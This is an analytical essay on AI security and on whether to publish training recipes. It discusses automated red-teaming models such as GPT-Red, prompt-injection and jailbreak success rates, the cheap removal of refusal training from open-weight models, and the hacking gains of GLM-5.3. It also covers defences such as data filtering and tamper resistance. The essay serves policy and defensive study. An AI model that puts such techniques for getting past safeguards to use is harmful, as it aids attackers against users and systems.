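| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

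The much-quoted 0.05% applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and to direct injections, in which a message in the chat tries to override instructions with higher authority. It doesn't cover text that a stranger hides in a web page or email. The Decoder reports a success rate of about 3.8% against Sol for what it calls stronger injections. The attacks from the 2025 competition are a fixed list, so perfect resistance to them is weak evidence of robustness by the standard Nasr and colleagues set.

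A model can become harder to attack simply by refusing more requests. OpenAI says it tested for this and found no loss of ordinary ability. Its attack tests excluded safeguards outside the model, so a real attacker should have less success than the table shows.

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. The company says that separating it from deployed models keeps its "malicious capabilities" away from hostile users. The paper outlines the method, but Yin and colleagues point out that the details of GPT-Red's training recipe are not public.

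Releasing GPT-Red's weights would probably help an attacker more than releasing its training recipe. Someone with the weights could start writing attacks immediately, while someone with only the recipe would need a model as capable as GPT-5.5, a large set of agent tasks and an enormous amount of computing. But secrecy also hinders defenders, because smaller developers can't use GPT-Red to strengthen their own models and outsiders can't repeat the test that produced the 0.05% figure.

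Some of the knowledge behind GPT-Red came from open work. Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, who co-authored GPT-Red, also helped develop the recipe that broke GPT-5.

### Self-play on an open framework

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), an academic group, had already tried self-play on a much smaller scale. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, they built Self-RedTeam on OpenRLHF, an open framework for RL. Wallace and colleagues list Self-RedTeam among the earlier projects most similar to theirs, though it deals with jailbreaks, while most of the work on GPT-Red concerned prompt injection.

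Self-RedTeam uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model decides whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused. The harmless requests teach the defender not to refuse everything that looks suspicious.

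Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for self-play. Suppose the judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and 0 for a plain refusal. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Let v be the defender's average score at that point. The defender could always refuse everything and score 0, so v can't be below 0. The attacker could always send the same prompt every time, so no prompt can produce a score below v. Therefore

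$$r(x, \pi_D^*) \ge v \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

where r is the average score and π*_D is the defender's strategy at equilibrium. In other words, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely. The guarantee depends on the judge, though, and an attacker that can fool the judge isn't covered. Nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium either, and the results suggest that it didn't.

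The model began as a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which somebody had already removed the safety training. Liu and colleagues trained one copy through self-play and another against a fixed set of attacks, adding some ordinary conversation to the training of both:

| Model | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, DAN | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Win rate in a chat comparison |
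|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 19.2% |
| Meta's official version | 67.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% | 14.6% |
| Trained through self-play | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of jailbreak prompts. Self-play gave the best resistance on both, but the model also refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, and its chat quality was well below that of Meta's version. OpenAI reports no such loss for GPT-5.6, perhaps because it mixed the attacks into a much larger training programme. An 8-billion-parameter model may also have less capacity to learn both to resist attacks and to stay helpful, but neither group tested these explanations.

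The group's main tests used fixed collections of prompts, the kind of evidence that misled the developers of the 12 broken defences. The tests show that self-play prepared the model for unfamiliar jailbreaks better than training on fixed attacks did, but not how the model would do against an attacker trained specifically against it.

Training one model as both attacker and defender uses less compute, but the finished defender has also been trained to write attacks. Liu and colleagues consider the danger minimal, partly because the model sometimes refused to play the attacker once it had learned to be safe. OpenAI avoids the problem by training two separate models.

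Attack recipes can serve the same purpose. *PISmith* (2026), which introduced one of the two recipes that later failed against GPT-5.6, suggests training its attacking model alongside the model being tested. A university group could do this with an open-weight model. It can attack GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's service but can't update the weights, so it couldn't train the two models together.

### How far more computing helps

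The amount of computing matters for both attack and defence. Without special training, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack in a single attempt, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red at first but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. GPT-5.6's resistance came after OpenAI had spent more on adversarial training than any academic group could.

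But Yin and colleagues' attacking model, which has 4 billion parameters, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.8% of cases. An earlier recipe had achieved nothing with the same small model and RL algorithm. The improvement came from a better training procedure, which is the kind of know-how a recipe contains. This is stronger evidence that a published recipe can help attackers than the results against GPT-4o, because the earlier methods had completely failed against Luna. OpenAI also learned of the weakness from the same publication.

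Developers have some advantages apart from computing power. During training, GPT-Red could often see the target's full record of actions and the probabilities it assigned to each word, which customers usually can't. OpenAI's researchers also don't get banned for attacking its models, and the company can fix problems before release. It says that after release it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. But an attacker needs only one weakness, while the developer has to protect the model against attacks nobody has thought of. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason research on defences lags behind research on attacks.

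The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Against GPT-5.6 Terra, 18.3% of single attempts worked, and ten attempts broke 45.0% of scenarios. Ten attempts would have broken 87% if each had the same independent chance of working, but some scenarios are much harder than others. Repetition still more than doubled the attacker's success rate, so a developer also needs to limit how many times someone can try.

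### Whether resistance carries over to other attackers

How secure a model looks depends on who attacks it. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In tests that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks, although OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult ones and some of the failures may be grading errors. Those attacks also came largely from GPT-Red, so the tests don't fully measure resistance to an independent attacker.

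Yin and colleagues trained an attacking model against two other models in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra, and its attacks on them often succeeded. OpenAI's announcement gives the 0.05% figure only for direct injections against Sol, so these results don't contradict it. But they do mean that customers can't assume the figure applies to every GPT-5.6 model.

SecOPD, a defence designed specifically to resist adaptive prompt injections, has also proved vulnerable. Yin and colleagues tested their attacking model on a Qwen model with this defence. The attacking model had not been trained against the defended model, but it succeeded in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts. A standard attack text had worked only 3.6% of the time.

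The weakness can persist in the next generation of models. GPT-6 Luna resisted every attempt by the untrained attacking model, but the version trained against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in nearly half the cases within ten attempts. Yin and colleagues suggest using their attacking model in adversarial training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. That should help against similar attacks, but a developer would still need to test the resulting model against an attacker that someone else trained differently.

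## Retraining a downloadable model

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it instead of tricking it. They can do this on their own machines as often as they like, and no provider sees the attempts. Training a model to stop refusing costs little and takes little expertise, so a recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning hardly helps with that. Teaching the model a skill it lacks requires suitable tasks, a way to score them and a lot of computing power, and a recipe can supply part of what is needed.

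### Removing refusals

A model that refuses a request often has the knowledge to answer it. The model acquired that knowledge in pretraining, and safety training then taught it to decline. Removing the refusals takes much less training than acquiring the knowledge did. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, using one chip. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) described doing the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes and to the 8-billion-parameter version in one minute. At $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 transaction price for renting an H100, those runs would cost $1.37 and about five cents.

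The published costs run from a few cents to about $200, and neither project used RL. Today's largest open-weight models cost more to retrain. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, so storing its weights takes ten H100s even at one byte per parameter. But ten hours on 16 H100s would cost about $440.

Most wrongdoers wouldn't have to pay even that, because once one person has removed a model's refusals, anyone can download the altered copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which describes refusal training as often easy for anyone with the weights to reverse.

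For some kinds of misuse, there may be no refusals to remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 30 hacking requests that had a clearly stated malicious purpose. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved writing a working attack on a known software flaw, where nothing in the request sounded malicious. AISI similarly found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but then did it when the testers asked again.

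CAISI treats such results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model, because its testers changed only the prompts, not the weights. However, removing refusals only gives access to what the model can already do. A model that can't write a working attack will comply with the request but produce an attack that doesn't work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. Its staff trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a different RL set-up for each field. For biology, the staff collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web as it trained on them.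 For hacking, they put it in a coding environment and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles where the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text.

The retrained models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. Both comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

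The conclusion depended on OpenAI's skill as an attacker, because a poor training method would have led its staff to underestimate the danger. OpenAI used its own training system and engineers with years of RL experience, so the study in effect gave the imagined attacker a better recipe than anyone had published. Releasing DAPO or any other open recipe of the time would not have changed the result.

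OpenAI's test of gpt-oss also relied on what the company knew in August 2025. The weights will stay available, and training methods will keep improving. An attacker in 2027 could use a method that OpenAI had no way to test, with better tasks written by a stronger model. A test of this kind gives an estimate for the day of release, and that estimate becomes less reliable every year. How fast this happens depends partly on how much of a model's skill comes from post-training, which the GLM-5.3 release later helped to show.

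The comparison with o3 measures absolute danger, since it places gpt-oss below a level that OpenAI had defined in advance. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, and the result would have been different if those models had been weaker.

### The tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, which offers the training service Tinker, ran a similar study in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its report, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), describes three kinds of test. The company's own evaluations covered weapons and hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.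 The company also fine-tuned the models to find the worst they could do.

In Thinking Machines Lab's own evaluations, both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The lab concluded from all three kinds of test that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It regarded it as important but not sufficient that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities, so it also considered whether Inkling might make existing ones easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound as well as text and is designed for customisation.

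The company has a financial interest in the answer because it charges customers for fine-tuning open-weight models. Its use of outside testers partly offsets this. A bigger limitation is that the conclusion covers only marginal risk. Inkling passed a comparison with the open models available in July 2026. A more dangerous model could have passed the same comparison in September, after the release of GLM-5.3 raised the baseline.

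### The same base model, with more than twice the score

GLM-5.3 is the clearest public case of post-training adding a dangerous skill. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and published the GLM-5.3 weights two weeks later. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both versions use the same base model and "every gain comes from post-training".

The size of the improvement varied a lot between tests:

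| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Completing attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 81.0% | 88.2% |

These are Z.ai's own measurements. GLM-5.2 could already find most of the known flaws in CyberGym, which left little room for improvement there. The large gains came in the later steps, where an agent has to turn a crash into control of the program. A high CyberGym score does not mean a model can readily find new flaws in software. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the paper introducing CyberGym reported 759 crashes, of which manual checking confirmed nine as previously unknown flaws.

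ExploitBench breaks those steps down using 41 tasks, each built from a real flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The scoring program runs the attack and checks for 16 achievements, from causing a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the average share of the 16 that the model achieves.

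GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model, so the difference between their scores is an unusually clean measure of what post-training can add. Both models learned the same facts about V8 in pretraining, so those facts can't explain the difference by themselves. However, Z.ai might have included descriptions of the same flaws in its new post-training data, and outsiders can't check.

### What outside testers found

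Two government bodies have measured both versions on ExploitBench, and their results broadly agree with Z.ai's:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Counting for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Achievements combined over three tries |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | Best of three tries |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% | One try |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July, CAISI had measured 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that in April became the first to build sophisticated attacks of this kind by itself. GLM-5.3's score is higher, but that may be because it is the best of three tries, so the scores suggest that the two models are in the same range without showing which is better. The best closed model in Z.ai's comparison scored 78.0%, well ahead of both.

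The Japanese evaluation almost produced the opposite conclusion. As 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16, far below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 scored under the same conditions. The testers read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Knowing how to run a model can matter as much as knowing how to train it. Testers can't conclude from a low score that an open-weight model lacks a skill, because an attacker can try other settings.

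After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack in eight tasks. GLM-5.2 reached it in none, and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, in one. All 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at Z.ai's usage prices, or $16.57 each. The institute ran V8 without the protections of a full browser, so none of these attacks would have been enough on their own to take over a computer. All the flaws were already known and patched.

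GLM-5.3 did worse on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the firm's best result for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, and added that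 defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it gains if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. CAISI and the Japanese institute found much the same abilities in GLM-5.3 as Anthropic did, so that finding doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. But the comparison of safeguards is Anthropic's own, and it used only simple techniques, which are a weak test of Claude for the same reasons that so many published defences failed.

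The safeguards also matter less than the comparison implies. Even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse as reliably as Claude does, anyone with the weights could have removed the refusals, probably for a few hundred dollars. Better refusal training would have stopped casual misuse, and misuse through services that host the model and don't let customers alter it. It would have delayed a group capable of running a 753-billion-parameter model on its own machines by only a day or so.

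### How much of Z.ai's recipe is public

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, but it published very little about how it got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The model card gives detailed settings for testing the model but omits the training data, RL environments, scoring rules, training settings and amount of computing used. It refers readers to a technical report on GLM-5, an earlier model, for further information. The original version of that report dates from February 2026, six months before GLM-5.3, so it can't describe the training that produced the new hacking skill.

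The software is more open than the rest. Z.ai published the code for slime, an RL framework it had developed for its earlier models. Outsiders can use it to move attempts and weights between machines, but they don't have the tasks to train on.

Accounts differ on where the hacking skill came from. In its model card, Z.ai calls the skill "emergent" and reports that it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise describes added data and environments that rewarded finding security flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the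 model's gains in general to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic environments.

Both accounts could be partly right. Z.ai may have trained the model to find flaws and then been surprised at how much better it became at exploiting them. The scores fit this, since exploitation improved far more than discovery, but they would also fit a model that had little room to improve at discovery on that benchmark.

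If the model needed practice at finding flaws to learn to hack, the environments that provided it are the dangerous part of the recipe, and a developer could withhold them and publish the rest. If enough practice at ordinary programming produces the same skill, any good recipe for coding agents is also a recipe for a hacking agent, and the developer has no particular part to withhold. Only Z.ai could settle which is true, by training the same base model again without the security tasks.

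Published recipes have not yet produced comparable results. The TMAX recipe, which includes some security tasks, barely improved a 27-billion-parameter model. The model Z.ai improved was much larger and stronger, and the published tasks may be too easy for a model like that. It would succeed at nearly all of them and so learn little.

Repeating the work would also take a lot of hardware. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the updates and the running averages that the training code keeps. For 753 billion parameters, that is 12 terabytes, or the memory of about 150 H100s, which would cost roughly $10,000 a day at the transaction price. Generating the attempts would require additional machines. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model would need far less memory, but nobody outside Z.ai knows whether that would produce the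 same gain.

A wrongdoer who wants an agent as good as GLM-5.3 has no reason to retrain a model, because the finished weights are free to download. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month. Z.ai's recipe would mostly interest other developers, who could apply it to their own base models, and the few attackers able to improve GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 could help those attackers with the engineering. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve a base model by training it, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

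### How far open-weight models lag

The danger of a retrained open-weight model depends on how capable the original model was, so the gap between open and closed models roughly limits what most attackers can do. In its July 2026 study, AISI estimated that gap at four to seven months for hacking. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured six to ten months.

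The estimate came from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for a technically minded novice to problems for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated networks. In one, an agent had to carry out a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, and AISI thought the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

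AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Nobody was defending the networks, so a model would probably do worse against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and the Japanese institute's experience with GLM-5.3 shows how much a few settings can lower a model's measured performance.

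Attacks with open-weight models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One long run on a simulated network | 
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

Each of these runs used 100 million tokens. DeepSeek's model was much cheaper than the others but didn't get as far through the 32-step attack. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker can afford many attempts at these prices, and someone running the weights on stolen computing power would pay nothing.

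AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In July, CAISI found that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 then closed most of that gap. Its weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range, though ExploitBench covers a narrower set of skills than AISI's tests.

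Post-training may help explain why the gap has narrowed. A developer that has to pretrain a new base model for each advance needs months and a very large cluster. Z.ai made its advance with a base model it already had, in the two months between its announcements, or somewhat longer if the work began before GLM-5.2 came out. Other developers with strong base models could do the same once they learn how, for example from a published recipe.

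### Filtering the pretraining data

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer who wants to release weights safely needs a model that lacks the dangerous skill. One approach is to filter texts about that skill out of the pretraining data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered documents on topics related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did no worse on the other measures. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

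This costs less to overcome than the number of steps suggests. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under nine hours, at a cost of about $24. The hard part for the attacker would be collecting that much relevant text and knowing which of it is correct, and a recipe for large-scale RL doesn't contain that text.

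RL may be poorly suited to restoring knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. A model that was never trained on a subject will fail nearly every task in it, so RL will have almost no successes to reinforce. The attacker would first have to fine-tune the model on the missing texts. O'Brien and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so it is unknown how a filtered model would respond to fine-tuning followed by RL.

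The researchers also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool would put it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's pretraining data, but in its worst-case study it let the model browse the web, which restored access to some of that material. A filter therefore protects most when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find online.

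Hacking is harder to prevent by filtering pretraining data. Much of the skill overlaps with ordinary programming, which customers want, and a model that practises in an environment can learn from its own attempts without reading about attacks. Thinking Machines Lab expresses hope for filtering only against dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls even that an open research question. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a dangerous skill in a finished model would have to repeat pretraining to remove it this way. Even then, attackers could start from an unfiltered model that somebody else had released.

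### Weights that resist retraining

Another approach is to train the finished model so that further training has little effect. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusted the original weights to make the simulated attack less successful. They reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

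Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the attacker's training set-up defeated safeguards that had looked durable in the original tests. Developers had also tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections too narrowly. Someone retraining a model has more freedom than someone writing prompts, because they can change the data, the learning rate, the length of training or the whole method.

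Published recipes make it easier to retrain a downloadable model. A safeguard tested only against short fine-tuning runs may not survive thousands of steps of RL with settings that already work on similar models. The same recipes would let a developer try that attack before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with its private recipes. AISI doesn't think any current approach guarantees the safety of an open-weight model, but expects that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

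## Withholding, staging and regulating recipes

No current safeguard reliably protects downloadable weights against retraining, so a developer's main decision is what to release. A company can keep weight files on a few guarded servers. A recipe is harder to withhold because parts of it exist only in the memories of the people who developed it, and other groups can work it out independently.

### How training methods leak

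*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies could protect their methods. It draws on a literature review and consultations with 20 experts on AI and security. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers most of a recipe, including training code and data-cleaning methods, but not the raw datasets.

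A recipe usually exists in several forms, so a thief could copy the code from a researcher's laptop, steal an internal document or persuade an employee to describe it. Many valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. DAPO's Clip-Higher technique, for instance, only raises one limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The RAND team gives the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A complete pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal.

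Outsiders can sometimes infer a method by using the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the reasoning model, a concept that competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

One paper lists 44 ways to obtain a company's methods, 38 of which also appear in an earlier RAND report on stealing weights. The other six include coaxing information out of employees, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The paper's experts considered careless talk and other human weaknesses the most serious threat. They also judged that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

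The report then describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, sharing only with teams that need the information |
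| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Shielded buildings, security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

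RAND doesn't estimate how much money each security level would cost. The first two add little to what a well-run company already does, and staff start to notice the restrictions at the third. The fourth and fifth would change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a serious handicap in AI research because people often need to combine results from different areas. Construction and security clearances can take years and may require government help. The experts mostly agreed on how much such measures would burden an organisation, but not on whether the protection was worth it.

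Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Applying the method requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief without those could still sell it to somebody who has them.

All five levels protect against theft, but none stops another group from discovering the same method independently, which is how the best-known secret in reasoning models became public.

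### How long the o1 method stayed secret

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The company disclosed that it had used large-scale RL and that performance improved with more of it. It withheld the algorithm, data and settings, and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

| Date | Release | Time since o1 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview, with the method withheld | |
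| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with weights and an outline of the method | 4 months |
| March 2025 | DAPO, with code, problems and settings | 6 months |
| May 2025 | Open-R1's reproduction of DeepSeek's distilled models | 8 months |

DeepSeek withheld its code and data, which delayed a complete public recipe by about two months. During that time, a group that followed only DeepSeek's published outline could end up with a much worse model, as DAPO's developers did on their first attempt.

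The four months between o1 and DeepSeek's R1 don't show how fast a newcomer could have caught up. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it already had an algorithm and people who knew how to use it. It was also a large operation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training the base model left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. Most university groups had to wait until somebody published a recipe.

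OpenAI also gave competitors a large clue by announcing that RL worked. A company that used a new method only internally, without describing it or selling the resulting model, might keep its lead longer. Such cases are hard to study because outsiders don't know about them. The o1 timeline is therefore good evidence about methods behind a famous product, but weak evidence about other methods.

Comparisons of finished models give leads of a similar length. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. For hacking, AISI now puts the gap at four to seven months. These figures include the time needed to pretrain a model and prepare it for release, so they don't directly measure how long a method stays secret.

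OpenAI has also withheld the full recipe for GPT-Red, its attacking model. Two months after the announcement, Yin and colleagues published a far smaller attack recipe that worked against two models in the GPT-5.6 family. An attacker who wanted to break those models no longer needed OpenAI's recipe, although Yin and colleagues hadn't rebuilt GPT-Red.

### Copying the result without the recipe

A group can use distillation to reproduce much of what a recipe achieves without knowing the recipe. It sends a large set of questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and collects the answers along with the reasoning. It discards the answers that fail a check and fine-tunes its own model, the student, to imitate the rest. The group doesn't need RL software or have to design a reward.

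Distillation is often cheaper than RL and can work better, as it did in DeepSeek's own comparison. Open-R1 used 350,000 examples of reasoning. Generating that many would cost $3,500 if each had 5,000 tokens and the teacher cost $2 per million tokens. The token count and price are assumptions, and failed answers would add to the cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation from reasoning models among the innovations that helped DeepSeek compete with US companies that had far more computing power.

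The owner of a closed model can make distillation harder by hiding the model's raw reasoning, limiting requests and closing suspicious accounts. None of this is possible once the weights are public. Withholding the recipe while publishing the weights, as DeepSeek and Z.ai did, therefore does little to stop others from making models with similar skills.

But a student model trained by distillation learns only from its teacher's outputs, so a teacher that reliably refuses to write attack code provides no examples of it. The student also seldom becomes better than its teacher at the skills it copies, and the group training the student still needs its own recipe to train the next teacher. Secrecy about recipes therefore hinders groups that want to advance the frontier more than groups that are catching up with it.

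### The case against security by obscurity

Computer security specialists have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Specialists call relying on attackers not knowing how a system works "security by obscurity", and most consider it inadequate.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. They object to depending on it, because the owner becomes overconfident and fewer outsiders look for mistakes. They give the example of AOL and Netflix, which published user records they believed were anonymous, only for researchers to identify people in them. These failures made organisations more careful about publishing such data, and research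 on the problem produced differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a dataset reveals about any one person.

The argument applies well to a recipe that describes how a developer defended a model. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, failed more often when the attacker knew its design. Keeping the design secret stopped some attacks, but the defence was weak either way, and its users were better off knowing that.

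Kerckhoffs's principle applies less well to a recipe that somebody could use as a tool. Kerckhoffs was writing about a system whose owner can replace it if it proves weak. If a published RL method helps a fraudster train a more persuasive model, there may be no system to repair. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and research groups, makes this point about realistic fake video. Such video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so a researcher has no obvious person to warn.

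Hall and colleagues also write that security engineers can usually publish a system's design without publishing the private data it handles, whereas an AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private or under copyright. They add that publishing the measure a system optimises can make that measure easier to game, a problem for which they see no good parallel in security. For an RL recipe, the measure is the scoring program, and publishing it exposes every shortcut it allows. This can also help, because outsiders can then report the flaws.

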